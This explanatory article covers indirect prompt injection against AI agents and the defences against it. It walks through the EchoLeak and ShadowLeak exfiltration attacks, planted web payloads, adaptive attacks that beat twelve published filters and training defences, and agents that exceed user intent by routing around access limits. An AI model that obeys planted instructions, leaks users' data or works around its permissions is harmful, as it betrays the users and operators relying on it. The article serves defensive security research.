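# Designing AI agents to resist misuse when they work with other systems and other agents

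## How agents connect to other systems, and why text can misdirect them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It can search the web, edit files, send messages, fill in forms and spend money. Most agents read websites and emails that strangers wrote, call software that other companies host, and hand parts of a job to other agents. An agent that reads a misleading page may act on it with whatever access its user has granted, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

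Someone who controls a page can therefore plant instructions in it for agents to read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never addresses the agent directly, and the user usually never sees the planted text. In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. Under its principle "Securing agents' interactions", agent systems should "safeguard sensitive data and prevent misuse when interacting with other systems or agents". According to the framework, an attacker can make a harmful action look necessary for the agent's goal or exploit a weakness in the tools and sub-agents that the agent uses. The framework doesn't specify most of the engineering needed to prevent this.

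### The loop and its four layers

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as working in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs human input. Suppose a user asks an AI travel agent for a hotel near a conference at under 200 euros a night. The travel agent runs a search, opens a hotel's page, and writes a summary that gives the price, the cancellation terms and how to pay. It sends the summary to a booking agent, which holds the user's payment card and makes the reservation.

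Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write each turn of such a loop as a draw from the model:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $f$ is the model, $p$ is the user's request, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the record of all earlier actions and their observations, and $M_t$ is whatever the agent has stored in memory. After each action runs, it joins the record along with its observation. If the travel agent opens the hotel page at step 3, the page's text is part of the model's input at step 4 and every later step. The user's request and the hotel's text are both inputs to the model, and nothing in the formula gives the request more authority. If the agent saves a note about the hotel in its memory, the hotel's text can influence later tasks too.

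In a March submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) distinguishes four layers of an agent. The model supplies the underlying capability. The tools limit what the agent can do; the travel agent has a search tool, a page reader and a channel to the booking agent. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps the loop going. It can also include fixed rules, such as asking the user before any payment. The execution environment is the machine or container where all this runs, along with the files, network addresses and credentials the agent can reach from it.

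Anthropic says that most security testing looks at the model, although the harness and the environment have more effect on how much harm a mistake does. A booking agent that falls for a planted instruction can do little harm if its environment gives it access to only one payment service, with a cap of 200 euros. The same mistake is far worse on a machine with open network access and stored passwords. Anthropic sells models, so it has some interest in pointing to the layers its customers configure. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, takes a similar position. It goes further by arguing that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats any program it runs.

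### Protocols, sub-agents and trust boundaries

Agents use two open protocols for much of their communication with the outside world. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024 and gave to the Linux Foundation about a year later, connects AI applications to tools and data sources. Through MCP, the travel agent could use a hotel search that another company hosts. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find one another and exchange tasks, so the booking agent could belong to a different firm.

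Agents also divide work inside a single product. One agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts and gives them to other agents, called sub-agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the sub-agents are additional copies of Claude that work in parallel. For security purposes, they are separate parties even though they share the same software. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines a principal as any separately addressable participant whose outputs can affect the others, so the travel agent and the booking agent are two principals even if the same model drives both.

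A trust boundary exists wherever data or requests pass between parties that do not deserve the same trust. The hotel booking has at least five.

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User to travel agent | A request, with permission to act on it | The agent reads the request more broadly than the user meant |
| Search tool to travel agent | Results from another company's software | The operator changes what the tool returns after the user has approved it |
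| Hotel page to travel agent | Text that a stranger wrote | Instructions arrive mixed with facts |
| Travel agent to booking agent | A summary in the travel agent's words | The summary loses the record of which parts came from the page |
| Booking agent to payment service | A charge to the user's card | The card and the client are valid, and the service has no record of whose text prompted the charge |

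### Why a label on the text is not enough

Older software faced a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) against expecting the same fix for language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the tokens so far and has no separate channel for commands. He concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and should design for the risk that remains.

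A harness typically wraps each piece of text in a role tag that marks it as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself, and training teaches the model to give these roles different weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether models preserve these distinctions internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only from differences the tags caused. They then tested the classifier on text whose style did not match its tag. For three models, when text was written in a user's style but tagged as tool output, the classifier gave an average probability of 79 to 88 per cent that it was user text.

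Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with that confusion, from 2 per cent where the classifier measured the least to 70 per cent where it measured the most. This correlation could have another cause, so a second test matters more. The researchers reworded the planted text in a set of chat attacks, keeping its argument but removing the style that imitated a trusted source, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

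In the same paper, when an agent summarised a web page containing a plain planted command, most of the models obeyed in 0 to 2 per cent of runs, and one small model in 26 per cent. Text that imitated a more trusted source raised the rates to between 56 and 70 per cent. Ye and colleagues infer that the models had memorised familiar attacks and had not learned to track who is speaking. The models tested came from OpenAI's gpt-oss, o4-mini and GPT-5 lines, which newer models have since overtaken. The percentages may therefore no longer hold, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks is the more useful finding.

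It is uncertain how permanent this weakness is. A preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), claims to prove that no defence can be perfect while instructions and data enter a model in the same numerical form with no enforced separation. Even if the proof is correct, it does not set a minimum rate at which attacks must succeed, nor does it rule out new architectures that keep instructions and data apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences located in the model. *SecPO* (2026) proposes training a model to expect untrusted data in a separate message role, but acknowledges that attackers can still imitate the markers of a trusted message.

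An agent that ignored every instruction in outside text would fail at many legitimate tasks. A hotel may use its web page to ask guests to pay a deposit, or to send their arrival time if they expect to come after ten, and a competent agent should comply. Siu and colleagues therefore reject definitions that count any command inside data as an attack. They define indirect prompt injection as a case where the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. It would be an injection if the agent followed an instruction on the page to send the card details to an unrelated address, but not if it paid the deposit, which serves the booking.

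The definition is sensible but hard to apply while an agent is running. A monitor would have to identify which input caused a given action, where that input came from, and what the user wanted. Siu and colleagues represent these abilities as "oracle functions", idealised components that may have no perfect implementation. The cause is especially hard to identify because it lies somewhere in a neural network's computations, and no program log records it.

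### A deputy with two masters

Computer scientists met this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler used its own permission to open the file, and the billing records were lost.

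Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the operators who licensed it, but had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on behalf of a party who lacks that authority. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have helped for long, because the directory held other sensitive files. The engineers added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but they soon encountered programs that needed more than two.

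Hardy came to prefer a solution based on capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. A customer who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so couldn't give one to the compiler.

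The booking agent is in the same position as the compiler. The user authorizes it to pay, but it gets the payee's details from a summary based partly on the hotel's page. If planted text has changed the payee, the agent follows a stranger's instructions when it spends the user's money, even though every credential is valid.

A language model is also harder to repair than the compiler. An engineer could change the compiler's code to specify which authority it was using for each write. A language model blends its sources as it computes the next token, and there is no line of code to change, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities remain useful because they work outside the model. If an agent's delegated credential can only pay a set amount to one hotel, the agent can do little damage with it, however badly the page has misled the agent.

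### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two older principles explain why such limits work. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for shared computers. Least privilege means that every program and user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". In one of the paper's examples, an airline reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he supplies, but the airline may reasonably bar him from printing the whole passenger list.

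For the hotel booking, least privilege means that the travel agent can read pages and send a summary but cannot access the card. The principle also applies within a tool: Anthropic points out that an agent that makes payments doesn't need to be able to pay just anybody, and an agent that reads email doesn't need access to all of it. However, the protocols that connect agents to tools support such fine limits unevenly.

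Saltzer and Schroeder add that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The payment service can establish that a request came from the booking agent, but it also needs a way to detect that the payee's name came from a web page by way of a summary. The ordinary check on the sender does not reveal this, so the charge passes.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes checking an agent's actions at its action boundary, where it touches files, commands and networks. A reference monitor, a small program separate from the model, would permit or refuse each action under a written policy, and outside content could not expand what that policy allows. Information-flow control would add labels that follow data from its source and limit where it may go. The paper analyses eleven attacks on agent products and finds that all of them involved a failure to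 control information flow and six also involved excessive privilege.

In one of these cases, a coding agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its makers had exempted a routine network diagnostic. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out through the exempt command, which bypassed the approval rule.

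Writing the policy is the hard part. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent's purpose comes from a request such as "find me a hotel near the conference", and the task may turn out halfway through to require sending a message or checking a calendar. A person or program has to turn the request into exact permissions and revise them as the task changes, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats as an unsolved research problem. Developers can set tight limits from the start on an agent built for one workflow, but doing the same to a general assistant would make it much less general.

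David C passes on a blunter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The hotel has no right to charge the user's card at will, so an agent that reads the hotel's text shouldn't have that right either. The user, or a component that never sees the page, must approve the payment. This is a good rule for card payments, but applying it to every action would bring back much of the work the user hoped to avoid. People who face hundreds of approval requests also start to approve them without reading them, which Anthropic calls consent fatigue.

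### What changes when agents work together

Giving the page to one agent and the card to another partly follows the rule. Anthropic acknowledges that a multi-agent design can improve security by keeping untrusted content in a separate context and limiting the damage from any one compromise. How well this protects the user depends on the handoff between the agents, and the NIST submission describes three risks in that handoff.

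Agents may trust text more as it passes from one agent to another. The booking agent would probably treat a raw web page with some suspicion. It is likely to trust a summary from the travel agent more, although that summary may repeat an attacker's text straight from the page. Anthropic knows of no established way to verify the integrity of what passes between agents.

It is also unclear whose permissions apply when the travel agent delegates a payment. The booking agent could act with the user's full authority, the travel agent's, or its own. If the booking agent then calls a third agent to issue an invoice, the same credentials may or may not be passed along. Anthropic describes this as a significant unsolved problem that regulated companies are already asking about.

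Agents can also reach a false consensus. If the orchestrator asks three sub-agents whether the hotel is genuine and an attacker controls one of them, the compromised agent can send the others a persuasive message in plain language, which is harder to validate than the fixed message formats of older distributed systems. Even without such a message, their agreement may mean little, because all three may have relied on the same evidence, such as the hotel's own page.

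Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic describes uncompromised agents that stay within their permissions and pursue the user's goal, but still do something the user never meant to authorise. An agent told to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person may delete both sets when the user meant only the overlap. An agent without access to email may find that it can pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation. An agent barred from the personnel system may work out salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read.

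These cases contain no malicious text for a filter to detect. They also fit poorly with NIST's usual definition of a security incident, which is based on action "without lawful authority". Tight permissions and a pause before irreversible steps would still limit the damage, which is one reason to prefer controls that do not depend on detecting an attacker.

A failure that involves several agents may not be caused by their interaction. Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure. An inherited failure stays much the same if the agents are disconnected. In an amplified failure, the interaction makes an existing weakness more likely, more lasting or more damaging, or gives it more privilege. A composition-induced failure appears only when separate parts are combined. For example, one agent may know the dates of someone's trip and another that person's home address, and a reader with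 access to both knows when the house will be empty. A structurally multi-agent failure, such as collusion or vote rigging, violates a property that exists only among several principals.

To apply the distinction to the hotel booking, a tester can give the planted page to a single agent that both reads the page and holds the card. If that agent makes the wrong payment as often as the pair does, the failure is inherited, and the second agent does not account for it. If the pair makes the wrong payment more often because the booking agent trusts the summary, the handoff has amplified an ordinary prompt injection. A rigged vote among three sub-agents needs a different comparison, because removing the other voters would remove the vote. For such cases, Yang and colleagues call for experiments that preserve the relation between the agents, for instance by keeping all three voters and changing only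 which of them the attacker controls.

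## The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A single agent can leak data if it connects enough systems. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak what it found in such a search by sending one email. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed it on 11 June 2025.

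Aim Labs described the attack as "zero-click" because the victim never has to open the email or follow a link. The attack still depends on the victim asking Copilot a question that brings the email into its search results.

### From an email to an outgoing request

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for passages that match the user's question and adds them to the model's input, and the model bases its answer on them. An outsider's email sits in the same mailbox as internal messages, so the search can return it. The researchers wrote their email to match many likely questions.

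Suppose an employee asks how a project is going. The search returns the project's files and the outsider's email, and the model reads them together. Instructions in the email lead the model to add an image to its answer and put confidential information in the image's web address. The employee's browser automatically requests the image, and the attacker's server records the address, so the attacker gets the information even if no picture loads.

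Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the report from Aim Labs, explains how the attack got past four safeguards.

| Stage | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the model | A classifier that looks for planted instructions | The email read like a message to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| The model puts an outside address in its answer | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
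| The browser requests the image | A content security policy, which lists the sites a page may load images from | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |
| The employee reads the answer | Copilot's references to its sources | The email told its reader not to mention it |

Once the search had returned both the outsider's email and the internal files, no safeguard kept them apart. Ravia calls this failure an "LLM scope violation," in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that reaches protected files through a more privileged program, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

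The link filter and the list of sites were ordinary software, and an engineer could close their gaps. The classifier's task was harder because an email that asks its recipient to gather project files may be legitimate. Detection filters generally do badly against attackers who reword their text.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, reports that Copilot now strips the overlooked link format and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. According to Ravia, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack before the fix.

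Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, and Aim Labs knew of none. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both records list the attack as requiring no privileges and no action from the victim.

Reddy and Gujral also rate eight possible defences against the steps of the attack. They ran no experiments, so the ratings are only informed judgement, and one is doubtful. In their table, they rate using internal sources by default as failing to stop the zero-click leak, but in the text they argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, because Copilot can't follow instructions in emails it never reads.

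### Controlling outgoing connections

The attacker gains nothing until a request leaves the system, so a designer can block all outgoing connections by default and permit only those that the product needs. EchoLeak shows that a list of approved sites is not enough, because an outsider may be able to use the services on those sites. Aim Labs first found a route through SharePoint, an approved Microsoft service, that required the victim to accept an invitation, and then found one through Teams, also approved, that did not.

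A stricter design sends every image request through a proxy, an intermediary server that accepts only addresses that the application has signed and set to expire after a fixed time. The model can't forge the signature, so an address with a secret added to it fails the check. Another design lets an agent visit only addresses that a trusted source returned. An attacker might still pass on a little information through the agent's choice among permitted addresses, but far less than through an address the agent wrote itself.

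These controls have to apply wherever the request starts. The request came from the employee's browser in EchoLeak, but from the provider's servers in ShadowLeak, a similar attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. In ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email led the agent to search a connected Gmail inbox and visit an address that carried the data. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that an employer's monitoring of its own computers could miss the leak entirely.

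### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

EchoLeak was possible only because Copilot could access company data, read email from strangers and send requests out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that any agent that can do all three is open to data theft, and that users should avoid the combination.

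Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session. A task that needs all three requires human supervision or "another reliable means of validation". Meta took the name from a guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025) writes in *The Rule Of 2* that the guideline dates from 2019 and that code should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

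| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | Can process untrustworthy inputs | An outsider's email |
| Access | Access to private data | Can access sensitive systems or private data | Mail, files and chats |
| Effect | Can communicate externally in a way that could steal data | Can change state or communicate externally | The image request |
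| Where it applies | The combination of tools | One session | One answer from Copilot |
| If all three are present | Avoid the combination | Require supervision or validation | Copilot answered without approval |

Both rules would have flagged Copilot, but only if the designer noticed that it met the third condition, the ability to communicate externally. Copilot could not send emails on its own, so someone reviewing its tools might have concluded that it had no way to communicate with outsiders, but the page that displayed its answers provided one. Willison explicitly covers this case: he counts loading an image, and even offering the user a link to click, as external communication.

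### What each restriction costs

With untrusted content removed, Copilot would answer from internal sources unless an employee asked it to use outside mail. An answer about a project could then miss the client's email that moved the deadline. Meta's equivalent for an email agent is to read messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends, which would leave much of a normal inbox unread. Both restrictions can still fail, since a colleague can paste a stranger's text into an internal document.

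Removing Copilot's access to private data would defeat the product's purpose, because employees use it to ask about their company's files. Removing that access suits other work, such as one of Meta's examples, a research assistant that browses the web in an isolated environment without the user's logins.

For an assistant that only answers questions, blocking the routes through which data can leave is the least disruptive defense. The employee loses external images and some clickable links. Willison found that vendors had almost always fixed such leaks this way.

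Restricting outside actions limits an agent more when its job is to act outside the company. Meta would let an email agent write to trusted recipients freely, but to anyone else only after a person had checked the draft. In Meta's travel assistant example, the agent reads the web and holds private details, so it asks the user to confirm every reservation and deposit. This risks consent fatigue, where users approve requests without checking them.

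### What can go wrong with two conditions

Suppose an agent reads suppliers' emails and updates payment records, but cannot contact anyone outside the company. It meets only two conditions of the trifecta, so the trifecta does not cover it. An instruction planted in an email could still make the agent change a supplier's bank account number, and the next payment run would send the money to the attacker. The Rule of Two covers this agent because editing the records changes state. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that the trifecta deals only with data theft and welcomes Meta's wider condition.

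An agent that satisfies the Rule of Two can still do harm. An email summariser, for example, may be able to read a private inbox but not send or change anything. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text in an email altered an unguarded summariser's output. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome that its rule doesn't address, but the consequence depends on what the reader does next. An employee who finds a false account number in a summary may transfer money to it himself.

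An agent that reads the open web and submits forms could still post spam to other people's sites, even without access to private data. An agent that reads only trusted text could still delete production files by mistake. Meta says the rule does not cover spam or mistakes, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

The definition of "session" is also a problem. Meta treats a fresh context window, meaning a model input with no earlier text in it, as the start of a new session. If an agent reads a hostile page, saves a note, and opens that note in the next session as an internal document, the second session appears to have no untrusted input even though the model is reading the attacker's words. The rule would work only if the note kept a label showing where its contents came from.

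### How a second agent can restore the missing condition

Splitting a task between agents creates the same problem within a single job. In the hotel booking, each agent appears to lack one of the conditions, but the summary passes the hotel's text to the agent that holds the card.

The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated this on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, in an attack included in Willison's posts tagged “lethal-trifecta” (2025). A web page disguised as a technical guide led the main agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. The agent then had a browser sub-agent visit a malicious site, and the visit leaked the data. A check of the main agent alone could have missed the leak through the sub-agent.

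Tools can combine in the same way. Willison warns that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and no single vendor can check the combination. He cites a GitHub MCP server that met all three conditions by itself: it could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes.

A designer therefore has to count the conditions across every agent and tool that the data can reach, and treat an agent's output as untrusted once that agent has read untrusted text. The booking agent would then ask for confirmation whenever a web page had contributed to the summary, which is nearly always the case for hotel bookings.

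### Attacks on the public web

Researchers created EchoLeak as a demonstration. To find out whether anyone was planting such instructions in real attacks, Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. It looked for known prompt-injection phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. In April 2026 Google reported that the number of injections it classed as malicious had grown by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

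Google published no absolute numbers with the 32 per cent figure, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Most of what the team found was pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries and efforts to keep AI agents away. It found a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it published looked like a site owner's experiment. The archive omits most social media and cannot contain private email, the channel EchoLeak used.

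In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the missing counts for an earlier month. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 crawl for 3,963 known phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. These pages belonged to only 285 hosts, and site operators had placed 80.6 per cent of the injections themselves. Two further data sources brought the total to about 15,300 injections, many of which were meant to protect content from AI systems or to identify AI visitors.

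Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing such text. Smaller models complied in up to 8 per cent of trials when they received the page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the input kept the page's structure. The trials only tested summarising, so they don't show how often an agent with tools would take a harmful action.

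Both studies searched for known wording, so they probably make the web look safer than it is. Given what Ye and colleagues found about familiar commands, such searches find the attacks that models are most likely to ignore and can miss the more dangerous ones.

Forcepoint, which sells protection against indirect prompt injection, published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. It describes ten live pages whose hidden or visible text asked agents to send $5,000, delete files, reveal keys or refuse to discuss the page. Sewani shows that the text was there but gives no evidence that any agent obeyed it. He infers organised tooling from wording that recurs across sites, but site owners may have copied a well-known line. One of the pages that asked for a key also mentioned a "flag", the usual word for the prize in a hacking exercise, so it may have been a puzzle.

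Other security companies have reported more deliberate attempts. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports a March 2026 finding by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, of a page that used planted text to get past an AI ad reviewer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found later. One used a fake documentation page for a programming library, which told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Most spending caps would allow such a small sum, but a list of approved payees would block the payment.

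## Filters and model training tested against attackers who adapt

Some safeguards try to stop an agent from obeying planted text without taking away any of its tools or permissions. The Microsoft classifier that missed the EchoLeak email was one. With such a safeguard, the travel agent can still open any hotel's page and send any message to the booking agent. The user is safe only if the model ignores the planted instruction or a filter catches it first. Developers like these defences because, in principle, the agent stays as useful as before.

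### Training, classifiers and prompts

A developer can train the model itself to ignore injected instructions. Each training example pairs a user's request with a document that contains an injected instruction, and the model learns to complete the request as if that instruction were not there.

A classifier is a second model that scans text before the agent reads it, or scans the agent's answers and tool calls before they take effect. Many input classifiers are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Siu and colleagues point out that the same words can be legitimate in one task and an attack in another, so a classifier that receives only the words must block both or allow both.

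The easiest defence is to change the prompt. Spotlighting puts special markers in the model's input to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on that request. Both work with any model and need no training.

### Twelve defences under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, thought the earlier tests had been too easy. Testers had usually replayed a fixed set of old attacks or run a general attack program with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts for a particular defence.

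Three of their attackers were programs. The gradient attack used the model's internal values to estimate which wording changes would help. The researchers consider this method unreliable for text and used it on only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model wrote a text, received the defended system's response, and revised the text over five rounds. It had 32 such sessions per test case, and its weights changed as it learned. The search attack kept a pool of candidate texts and used a language model to write variations on them, with up to 800 queries to the target per scenario. The team also ran a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, which drew more than 500 people.

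Eight of the defences were tested against the search attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated office and travel tasks with planted instructions. The table compares the search attack's results with those of AgentDojo's own fixed attack. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro except in the test of MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection.

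| Defence | Type | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
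| Protect AI | Classifier | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | Second run of the agent, to compare tool calls | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2 per cent of the time. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but an agent using it completed barely half as many user tasks as an undefended one. PromptGuard left the agent about as useful as before but hardly protected it.

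The other four defences did no better. StruQ, which also trains the model, failed in every case the team tried. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret phrase after reading suspect text. Its makers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attacker got past it every time. RPO, an automatically tuned prompt, and Circuit Breakers, a training method, mainly target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's restrictions. Attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent of the time against Circuit Breakers.

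Some of the defences hindered the attacker. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75 to 47 per cent. Nasr and colleagues believe that an attack with a larger budget would overcome Spotlighting too, but they did not test this.

People were better attackers than the search program. At least one contestant succeeded in every one of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the program had one run. The best contestant to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent.

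Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including access to the classifiers' confidence scores, which an outsider would seldom see. They did this to find out whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. They left out structural defences such as CaMeL, which five of them had helped to design, because the way these defences are built would make the attack fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

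### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates security

AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place. The search attack succeeded in 75 per cent of the same scenarios, after a median of 58 queries. A tester who added Spotlighting and ran only the fixed attack would have measured a 0 per cent success rate and might have credited Spotlighting for it.

The two tests measure different quantities. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if attack text $x$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. A test on a list $L$ of $n$ known attacks reports an average:

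$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in L} s(x)$$

An attacker needs only one text that works, and can look for it among all the texts $B$ that the budget allows:

$$\max_{x \in B} s(x)$$

The average success rate across attacks can be 0 while the maximum is 1. Training a model on published attacks and then testing it on similar ones makes the average look better but may not change the maximum. Ye and colleagues found that models resisted familiar commands but obeyed reworded ones, which fits this pattern.

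Researchers on image recognition had the same problem years earlier. Training against a fixed set of doctored images did not protect a model from new ones. Training helped only when developers kept generating fresh attacks against the current model throughout, and only against the kinds of attack they generated.

OpenAI now trains its models against a stronger attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained through self-play, that looks for weaknesses the company can fix before release. OpenAI says its latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests, scoring too well for the tests to reveal much. If the lesson from images holds, this training will protect a model best against the kinds of attack GPT-Red can find.

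Even a defence that survives an adaptive test has withstood only the attackers in that test, with the budget they had, and a better attacker may still break it.

### Results for models released in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, gives results for several settings, including a benchmark of 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark with Anthropic, other developers and two government institutes, following a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. It replays a fixed list of 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models, so the attacks don't adapt to the model being tested, though the list is harder than most.

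Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool. The browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them. Anthropic's extra safeguards are probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block the agent's actions. The Claude figures below are for the model with extended reasoning on.

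| Model and setting | Attempts per scenario | Extra safeguards | Single attempts that succeeded | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | Off | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | Any that OpenAI's public service applies | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | Off | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
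| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | Off | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | Probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | Off | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |

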